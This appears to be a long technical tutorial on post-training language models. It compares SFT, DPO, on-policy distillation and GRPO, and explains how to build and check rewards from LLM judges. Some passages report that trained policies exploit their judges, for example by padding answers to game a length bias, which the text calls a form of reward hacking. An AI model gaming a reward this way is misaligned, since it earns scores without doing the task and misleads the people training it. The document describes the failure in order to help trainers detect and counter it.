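On Qwen3-8B, the prompt optimiser GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO, which had 24,000 rollouts, did better on competition mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a written record contains far more to learn from than a single score. An LLM judge that explains its scores can supply such a record, so a team that has already built a judge can try prompt optimisation before GRPO with little extra work. However, the model then has to process a long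 prompt with every request, and a prompt cannot give the model a skill it lacks.

### Examples, scores and occasional success

If a better prompt is not enough, the trainer should look for good example answers. A shop with a few thousand replies from its best staff can start with SFT, which is simple and comparatively cheap. Examples can also contain facts and rules the model doesn't know, like the unmentioned rule about VIP customers in the credit-decision test.

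GRPO makes sense when a program or judge can score answers reliably and the model already produces some good ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same two requirements and needs simpler software, so it is reasonable to try first, although GRPO did clearly better in Chaudhry's experiment. A trainer who has neither example answers nor a reliable score has to create one of them before any of these methods can work.

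Sometimes people can say which of two answers is better but can't give either a dependable score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its derivation begins with the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

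where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the formula for human preferences, only the difference between two rewards matters, so $c(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives a loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

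Here $h_\theta(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

DPO needs no sampling during training, so it takes much less compute than GRPO. But its preference pairs usually come from an older version of the model or from other models, so it lacks the protection against forgetting that on-policy data gives. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to improve Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics in Korean. The score on one benchmark rose from 31.2% to 44.1%, but the model lost 2.9 points on general tasks.

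| Method | What it needs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Some scored tasks, ideally with written feedback | The model can do the task once it has clear instructions |
| SFT | Good example answers | The model lacks knowledge, a rule or a format that the examples contain |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | A reliable score and occasional success | The trainer wants a quick improvement with simple software |
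| DPO | Pairs of answers with a preference | People can compare answers more reliably than they can score them |
| On-policy distillation | A better model with similar habits and accessible token probabilities | A suitable teacher exists, or several specialists need merging |
| GRPO | A reliable score, occasional success and compute for many rollouts | Scoring is much easier than writing, and the extra accuracy is worth the cost |

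### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's opinion of the student's own answers. The student first writes an answer. The teacher then reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. This is quick, because the teacher doesn't have to write anything. Each token's advantage is the difference between the two log probabilities:

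$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gave 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.9, the advantage is +1.1. Averaged over the student's answers, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher.

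Unlike GRPO, distillation gives each token its own advantage, so it needs only one answer per prompt rather than a group. *Motif 3* sampled one answer per prompt and switched off the programs that check answers, because the teachers' probabilities were the only signal needed.

SFT on the teacher's answers is simpler, but those answers rarely contain the student's own kinds of mistake. A student that goes wrong early in a long answer must then continue from text unlike its training data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* gives this as the reason for preferring distillation. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026), in *Typhoon-S*, added distillation after SFT while building an assistant for Thai and English. The average score rose from 37.5 to 43.9, and a score for writing Thai with the usual mixture of English words rose from 65.4 to 93.4. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. Only a quarter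 of the training steps used the student's own text, so even a modest share of such steps may help a lot.

### Merging specialist models

The best-known use of on-policy distillation in 2026 is to combine specialist models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on several domains at once can produce conflicting updates, while training on one domain after another makes the result depend on the order. With distillation, the student starts as a copy of the SFT model from which the specialists were trained, and each of its answers goes to the specialist for that kind of prompt.

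In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining skills in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement over the SFT model the combined model kept. In software engineering, for example, the SFT model solved 35.8% of problems, the specialist 51.2% and the distilled model 50.4%, so distillation kept 95% of the gain. The table shows averages over the three domains.

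| How the skills were combined | Share of the specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 94% |

Distillation reached the specialists' level in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 answers per domain, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. This comparison leaves out the roughly 150,000 to 175,000 answers used to train each specialist, so the whole process doesn't take fewer answers. But separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to start again.

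The teacher has to resemble the student. When Wenhan Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model, the student scored 51.6% on AIME 2026 instead of 65.3%, which was below its 54.5% before distillation. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start, the KL divergence between the student's token probabilities and the teacher's was about five times as large with the larger model as with the specialist. Training with a very different teacher should probably begin with SFT on its answers.

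Lambert traces multi-teacher distillation from MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Distillation is not always necessary. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that SFT on the specialist teachers' correct answers recovers most of the gain if those teachers have stayed close to the student. It also warns that distillation can cause forgetting. To counter this, Nemotron's developers used an earlier version of the student as the teacher for subjects without a specialist.

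### How often a group gives a signal

For GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, a group is useful only if it contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt. All $G$ answers are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
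|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time is as likely to be wasted as one it solves 5% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, about 12 in 13 groups of eight contribute nothing.

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table, because they require generating more answers. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, sampling 64 answers to it produces a mixed group 47% of the time. Dividing the same 64 answers among eight equally hard prompts produces 0.6 mixed groups on average. When there are plenty of hard prompts, it is better to try more of them than to sample each one more times.

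Partial credit can also create differences within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Training raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results, even on exact matches, and rewards that also counted overlapping words did better.

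The formula is of little use for judged tasks, where ties are rare. For these tasks, it is more useful to check whether the judge's scores vary more between different answers to a prompt than between repeated scorings of the same answer.

### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Developers often sample answers from the starting model and remove prompts that are too easy, as *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes. It is less clear how many hard prompts to keep. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that medium-difficulty prompts worked best for all three mathematics models it tested, though they beat the full dataset by less than 1 point. Training only on prompts the model had never solved lowered the average score by 1 to 11 points. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), however, hard prompts alone did best and easy prompts alone did worst. The two results are compatible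 if NebulaExp's hard prompts were ones the model occasionally solved.

Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a prompt's difficulty. A model with a 5% chance of solving a prompt will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. Deleting every prompt with no successes would therefore remove many that could become useful. It is safer to set them aside and retest them with the improved policy.

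In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and LoRA on either easy prompts or an equal mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. They graded difficulty by how many of ten different models solved each problem. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Training prompts | Counting | Graphs | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
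| 100 easy | 21.9 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
| 500 easy | 44.2 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| 100 mixed | 44.2 | 29.1 | 56.6 |
| 500 mixed | 35.5 | 34.0 | 55.7 |

On counting problems, training on 100 prompts of mixed difficulty worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which is the source of the claim that mixed prompts are up to five times as efficient. Larger mixed sets didn't improve the counting results, probably because every run had 300 steps, so the model saw each prompt less often. On graph problems, easy prompts worked slightly better. The harder graphs were larger, and the model often reached its length limit before answering.

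Bauer and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the run with 100 easy counting prompts became unstable. When Chaudhry repeated the counting task with three seeds and a longer answer limit, GRPO on easy prompts improved the model, and the evidence that mixed prompts improved it further was inconclusive. Mixed prompts are still a sensible default if the answers fit within the length limit, but the factor of five does not reliably predict how many prompts a trainer can save.

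The order of the prompts seems to matter little. A curriculum presents easy prompts before harder ones. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested curricula on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, with the same number of updates in each condition. They found no consistent advantage over random order for either SFT or GRPO. On the longest problems of one type, for example, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with a curriculum. But a curriculum came second in the NebulaExp comparison, ahead of mixed prompts, so it may help on some real datasets.

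Prompts also need to include cases where the model should not do what it is being trained to do. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model trained with SFT and then GRPO to call software tools. When the GRPO prompts included cases where no available tool was suitable, the model scored 88.5 on recognising such cases, compared with 78.3 when they did not. Similarly, a shop that trains only on prompts about late parcels could get a model that apologises for a delay to customers whose parcels arrived on time.

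### SFT before GRPO

A first stage of SFT can teach the form of an answer and help the model solve hard prompts at least occasionally. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% increases the share of groups of eight with both correct and incorrect answers from 8% to 57%. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics questions, grouped by how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved them in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the model had solved at least three times. SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better on questions the model had never solved, but made it fail some that it had previously answered correctly.

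Lu Ma and colleagues therefore alternated the two methods. Their system, ReLIFT, trains with GRPO and collects the questions on which every rollout fails. It gets solutions to these questions from a stronger model and, once it has enough, does one step of SFT on them. Before this training, the model averaged 31.4% on six benchmarks.

| Training | Average score (%) | GPU-hours | Example solutions |
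|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.0 | 64 | 46,000 |
| GRPO | 46.9 | 320 | 0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 50.8 | 508 | 8,640 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 416 | 8,640 |

When the SFT steps used randomly chosen easier questions, ReLIFT scored only 45.5%, so choosing the hardest ones mattered. SFT alone came within 4 points with less than a sixth of the computation, not counting the resources needed to produce the solutions. On the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, ReLIFT led SFT by 1 point. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) proposes a variation that needs fewer resources. It mixes a few demonstrations into reinforcement learning and gradually reduces their weight.

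In Kim and colleagues' work on Korean mathematics, GRPO helped more after a first stage of training. GRPO alone improved three models by only 0.2 to 3.4 points, but it added 2.7 to 8.7 points after a stage that trained about 100 neurons important for processing Korean. The training examples for this stage were solutions that included corrections of mistakes and moved from English through a mixture of languages to Korean. Llama also began to correct its own mistakes on harder problems in 71% of cases, up from 6%. But most of its gain in accuracy on these problems came from the first stage, which raised its score from 31.2% to 47.3%, while GRPO added only 2.7 points.

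GRPO is also a poor way to teach a model facts it lacks. For Thai law, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai combined GRPO with ordinary next-token training on legal texts, turning the next-token loss on at random during the run. This improved legal reasoning while preserving general abilities.

Too much SFT can make a model's answers so similar that GRPO has nothing to compare. In the building-code work, GRPO hardly helped after 12 passes through the examples because the model had become so certain of each token that it wrote nearly identical answers. After 10 passes, GRPO reduced the average number of structural edits needed from 29.2 to 23.0, but this was only 1.4 edits better than the best model from SFT alone. A trainer can save several SFT checkpoints, sample a group of answers from each and start GRPO from one whose answers are sometimes right and still differ. The SFT examples also need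 inspection, because GRPO may amplify any trick in them that earns a high score.

Even a good supply of mixed groups doesn't guarantee a gain. One developer applied GRPO after SFT to a model that turns questions into database queries. In the first attempt, every answer got the same reward in about 70% of the groups, and accuracy stayed flat. The developer then kept only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which cut the share of such groups to between 5% and 20%. Accuracy still barely changed, going from 36.9% to 36.2% on one test and from 82% to 83% on another, both within the margin of error. The learning rate may have been too low, since it was a fiftieth of the rate Bauer and colleagues used when they trained with LoRA too. The tests had only 149 and 200 questions, so the developer could also have missed a gain of two or three points.

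## Designing a reward from an LLM judge

An LLM judge can score qualities that a program can't check, such as tone. Because GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, the judge's scores don't need to be comparable across prompts. But the judge must distinguish between several rollouts that are often very similar.

The common formats differ in what the judge sees and in how many calls they take:

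| Format | Judge calls for 8 rollouts | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference answer | 8 | Questions whose correct content is known but can take many wordings |
| Single score | 8 | General qualities such as tone, with no reference answer |
| Pairwise comparison | 28 | Creative writing and other work that is easier to compare than to mark |
| Joint scoring of the group | 1 | Long agent rollouts that start in the same way |
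| Weighted rubric | 8, or 8 for each criterion | Expert answers with several separate requirements, as in medicine |

### Reference answers and single scores

If the shop has a good reply for each prompt, the judge's task might be:

> Here are a customer's message, a reply by an experienced member of staff and a new reply. From 1 to 10, how well does the new reply give the same information and make the same commitments? Ignore differences in wording.

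Writing $z$ for the reference answer and $s$ for the judge's score, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{s(x, y, z) - 1}{9}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Unlike SFT on the same reference, this reward lets the policy use its own words. On the other hand, a reply that is better than the reference may lose marks for being different.

Without a reference, the judge can give a single score:

> From 0 to 9, how good is this reply? A good reply apologises, says what will happen next and promises nothing that the order record does not support. Answer with one digit.

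Ten possible scores produce many ties. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, therefore used the expected score over the judge's token probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s \; p(s \mid x, y)$$

where $p(s \mid x, y)$ is the probability the judge gives to the digit $s$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that for one reply the judge gives 10% to the digit 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, and for another it gives 30% to 6, 60% to 7 and 10% to 8. The most likely digit is 7 both times, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8. The method requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which an open-weight judge always allows. It probably adds less when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because by then most of the probability is often on one digit.

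### Pairwise comparison

A pairwise judge chooses between two replies instead of scoring them:

> Here are a customer's message and two replies, A and B. Which reply is better? Answer A or B.

The reward is the share of comparisons that a rollout wins against the rest of its group:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the judge ranks four replies consistently, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

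A group of $G$ rollouts contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so judging each pair once takes 28 calls for eight rollouts, 120 for sixteen and 2,016 for sixty-four. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Yixin Liu and colleagues found that, with eight rollouts per prompt, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with single scores.

When the reward is a reply's win rate against the others in its group, the group's average reward is always one half because every comparison has one winner, so the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving. Yixin Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Win rates also discard how much the replies differ in quality, so four nearly identical replies get the same four rewards as four very different ones, unless the judge is allowed to declare a tie.

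### Scoring the whole group with RULER

A judge can also see all the rollouts at once. The best-known tool for this is OpenPipe's *RULER* (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards), which works with agents as well as single answers. The judge's task is roughly:

> Here are an agent's instructions and four attempts to carry them out. Score each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves the goal, and explain each score.

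One call returns all the rewards:

$$(r_1, \dots, r_G) = J(x, y_1, \dots, y_G)$$

Before calling the judge, the software removes repeated copies of the opening that the rollouts share, such as an identical system prompt (the standing instructions to the agent), so that the judge receives it only once. In an example from the documentation, three rollouts respond to a request for a joke about computers. The judge gives 0.9 to a joke about computers crashing parties, 0.5 to a plain pun and 0.1 to a fact about why the sky is blue. The software uses these scores directly as rewards.

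OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight, because very large groups can confuse the judge. The default criteria are general and the judge takes the goal from the agent's system prompt, so the reward will be vague if that prompt is. Trainers can add their own criteria, such as a penalty for emojis.

GRPO normalises scores within each group, which removes their average and scale but keeps their relative spacing. The documentation therefore isn't quite right to justify the method by saying that only the ranking matters. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle rollout's advantage is 0. If the judge raises the middle score to 0.85, the ranking is the same, but the advantage becomes 0.52.

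In *Show HN*, a Hacker News launch post, OpenPipe co-founder Kyle Corbitt reported that small Qwen2.5 models trained with RULER and GRPO beat the best prompted frontier model, OpenAI's o3, on all four tasks. They also beat models trained with hand-written rewards on three of the four, though the documentation describes that lead as slight. One reader asked why o3 had done so badly on the customer-support task. A weak prompt for o3 would exaggerate the trained models' advantage over it, but would not affect the comparison with hand-written rewards, which is more useful for choosing a reward.

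These results come from RULER's maker, OpenPipe, which sells training. CoreWeave bought OpenPipe in September 2025, according to Sacra's company profile *OpenPipe*, and W&B offers RULER as part of a paid training service. Four tasks are also too few to support the claim that the method works on any task. RULER is still a reasonable first reward for an agent because it needs only one line of code and no labelled data.

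### Weighted rubrics

A rubric divides a good answer into criteria that the judge can check one by one. The judge's task for each is short:

> Here are a customer's message and a reply. Criterion: the reply says when the customer will hear from the shop again. Does the reply meet the criterion? Answer true or false.

If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

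$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which they phrased positively ("avoids misinformation"), had a weight of 0.9. The shop's rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says when the customer will hear from the shop again | 1.0 |
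| Apologises for the delay | 0.7 |
| Uses the customer's name | 0.3 |
| Promises nothing that the order record does not support | 0.9 |

A reply that meets every criterion except using the customer's name gets 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90. A reply that invents a delivery date but meets every other criterion gets 0.69, while an honest reply that only forgets to say when the shop will write again gets 0.66. The shop would surely prefer the honest reply. In a weighted sum, good points can make up for a serious fault, so an unacceptable fault needs a much larger weight or a separate check.

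Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The reward that worked best was a single score from 1 to 10, given by a judge that saw the whole rubric, rather than a weighted sum of scores for the individual criteria. It did up to 31% better than a single score given without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria by physicians, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using one general rubric for all prompts worked less well than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each prompt required.

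GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench grader, so some of the larger gain on HealthBench may come from the policy learning what that judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but can't be explained this way.

In a smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues also tried SFT and compared several sources of rubrics:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
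|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| GRPO with a single score | 23.9 |
| GRPO with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| GRPO with a rubric an LLM wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| GRPO with a rubric people wrote | 34.8 |
| GRPO with a rubric an LLM wrote from a reference | 35.9 |

Giving the judge information about the right answer produced most of the improvement. Showing it a reference answer raised the score by 8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4. SFT scored lowest, but the test favors the rubric methods because they trained the model on the same kind of criteria used to grade it.

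### How to ask about each criterion

Details of the judge's instructions affect the trained policy too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. They used either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger gpt-oss-20b as the training judge, and the larger gpt-oss-120b as an independent judge for the tests. Their setup produced 16 comparisons for each design choice:

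- Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 led to a better policy than true or false in 10 of the 16, and in seven of the eight with the stronger judge.
- Giving the verdict first and the explanation second led to the best policy in 12.
- Checking each criterion in a separate call did better than checking the whole rubric at once in 10. When the 3B judge saw the whole rubric, it marked more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list.

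Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. An explanation written after the verdict can't change it, so its advantage over no explanation must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. Explaining first may have done worse because a weak judge can write a wrong explanation and then follow it.

The benefit of ratings is more convincing because Zhang and colleagues measured a likely cause, a reduction in the number of tied rewards in every setting. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings agreed less well with the majority verdict of three stronger models than true-or-false answers did, but training on ratings usually produced better policies. A judge can therefore be slightly less accurate and still more useful if it distinguishes answers that a coarser judge would treat as equal.

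### How noise becomes a full-sized update

Finer scores also bring in finer errors. Suppose a judge scores two groups of four replies:

| Judge's scores | Advantages with division by the standard deviation | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0, +1.22, −1.22, 0 | 0, +0.4, −0.4, 0 |
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 | 0, +1.22, −1.22, 0 | 0, +0.01, −0.01, 0 |

GRPO makes the same update for both groups, even though the first contains one clearly good reply and one clearly bad one, while in the second the judge might well reverse the order if it scored the replies again.

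Right-or-wrong rewards limit this effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that in a group of eight containing both right and wrong answers, the largest possible standard deviation is only 1.51 times the smallest. With graded scores, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. In that paper's recommendation task, the reward was the share of people who had named the suggested item, and an item named by one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as an item named by all 40.

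*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the answer's true quality $f_i$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. After normalisation, the share of the variation that comes from noise is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the true qualities in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in the judge's scores. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of only 0.01, noise accounts for 80%.

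Noise can also reverse the direction of an update, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. Take an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation $\sigma_f$ above the group's average. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the answer gets a positive advantage with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_f}{\tau\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, this is 86% if the noise is as large as the true differences, 70% if it is twice as large and 61% if it is four times as large. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, so a noisy judge can still train a policy, but more slowly. An error that always goes in the same direction, such as a preference for long answers, does not cancel.

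### Four remedies for noisy scores

Averaging several scores for each rollout reduces the judge's noise, and four independent scores halve its standard deviation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that writes its own criteria, criticises the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. They ran it several times and added up the scores, which gave more accurate judgments and a finer scale. They also shuffled the answers before each run so that no answer always benefited from its position. Each extra run increases the cost of judging.

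The trainer can also turn small differences into ties by rounding the scores. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives all four replies in the second group above a score of 0.8, so every advantage becomes zero. But rounding would still separate 0.74 from 0.76, and it can discard real differences, which seem to be what made ratings useful for Zhang and colleagues. A sensible rounding step is about as large as the change in the judge's score when it scores the same reply twice.

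A third option is to drop groups whose rewards vary little. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) ranks the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. The paper argues that when rewards hardly differ, the KL penalty and similar terms dominate the update, and the model drifts towards reasoning that looks varied but ignores the prompt. Filtering improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and running code. With an LLM judge, though, high variance can itself come from noise in the judge's scores.

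Finally, the trainer can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* found that, with a trained reward model, this raised the win rate of a Llama-3.1-8B policy from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *AlphaBet* (2026) found that, when a model was trained to forecast events, the division made its probabilities increasingly overconfident, although the model picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before.

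*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that dividing by the group's standard deviation helped a 2-billion-parameter model, even with fractional rewards. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation is a compromise that keeps updates a steady size without magnifying small differences in groups whose rewards are close. Neither this nor dropping the division helps much with pairwise win rates, which exaggerate small differences before GRPO uses them, so a pairwise judge needs to be able to declare ties.

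### Checking a judge against people

Before training, the shop could have two staff members compare 200 pairs of replies and measure how often the judge agrees with them. Both replies in a pair should come from the policy and answer the same prompt, because GRPO compares replies of this kind. A judge that can tell a good reply from nonsense may still choose poorly between two decent ones.

Agreement needs correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

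$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree on 76% of pairs, and would agree on 50% by guessing, then $\kappa$ is 0.52. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports values of 0.52 and 0.46 for two LLM judges on two recommendation datasets. Rewording the instructions also moved one method's win rate over another from 50.1% to 54.6% with the same judge, enough to turn a draw into an apparent success. Human agreement limits what one can expect, since people often disagree with one another too.

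Labelled pairs can be inexpensive. To test judges, Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved and edited each one to make a worse version. The shop could do the same by changing the date in a good reply or deleting the apology. In that test, a rubric helped judges of every size, and it helped small judges most. Zijun Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave judges criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. On a set of difficult comparisons, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 76% to 78%.

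Accurate judgments don't guarantee a good policy, so it is also worth testing whether the judge can improve answers without any training. Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from a fixed policy, had the judge pick the best, and had the independent judge score it. Picking from 4 answers raised the score by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2. If a judge can't pick better answers in such a test, GRPO is unlikely to improve the policy much with that judge's rewards.

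### Position and length bias

A judge has a position bias if an answer's place in the list affects its score. A trainer can test for this in pairs by swapping the two answers and counting how often the verdict changes. For a whole group, Corbitt suggests averaging the scores at each position over many runs. If the rollouts are in random order and the judge is unbiased, the averages should be equal. RULER had no safeguard against position bias when it launched, so a trainer who uses it should run this check or shuffle the rollouts.

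Length bias matters more in training than position bias, because a policy can write longer answers but can't choose where they appear in the list. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of tasks with GPT-5 as the judge. Average answer length rose by 33% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so the increase alone doesn't prove a bias. A direct test is to add a few sentences that contain no new information to some good replies and score them again. If the scores go up, the judge needs different instructions, or the reward needs a length penalty. Without such a fix, training will reinforce any padding the policy produces, which is one form of reward hacking.

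### Reasoning judges and small trained judges

Yixin Liu and colleagues measured how well Qwen3 judges agreed with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on scores from 0 to 9. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most untrained judges did better when they reasoned before scoring. Longer reasoning also helped trained 8-billion-parameter judges. Agreement was 79.9 for judges that wrote 43 tokens on average, 86.0 for those that wrote 200, and 89.3 for those that wrote 982.

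Training the judge made a larger difference. An untrained 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 41.7, or 60.9 when given a rubric for each prompt. After SFT on the large model's scores, it reached 87.8 without a rubric. A small judge can therefore closely imitate a large one on a particular kind of task, at a much lower running cost.

For reasoning judges, the training had two stages. SFT on the large model's reasoning and scores came first. GRPO followed, with a reward that depends on the distance between the judge's score $\hat{s}$ and the large model's score $s$:

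$$r(s, \hat{s}) = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A score that is off by 3 gets 0.89, and an invalid score gets −1. The second stage mainly taught the judge to finish its answers properly, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. Skipping the first stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 89.3 to 86.0. *LM as RM* describes a related approach, in which reinforcement learning on synthetic judgments trains the judge, which then trains the policy.

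High agreement on a fixed set of answers does not prevent a policy from exploiting the judge. Every policy that Yixin Liu and colleagues trained with a direct-scoring judge learned to do so, even when the judge's agreement was close to 90. The small judge also learns the large model's mistakes, which only a comparison with human judgments can reveal.

### FLIP: guessing the prompt from the answer

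Small untrained models are poor judges but fairly good writers. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, use this in a method called FLIP. The small model sees only the answer and has this task:

> Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response.

The reward is the overlap between the words of the inferred instruction $x'$ and those of the real one $x$:

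$$r(x, y) = F_1(x, x') = \frac{2 \times \text{number of shared words}}{|x| + |x'|}$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words in $x$. The shop's real prompt has 13 words: "Write a two-sentence reply to a customer whose parcel is a week late." From a good reply, the model might infer "Write a reply to a customer whose parcel is late", which has 10 words, all of them in the original. The reward is 20 / 23 = 0.87. From an advertisement, it might infer "Write an advertisement for running shoes", which shares one word, and the reward is 2 / 19 = 0.11.

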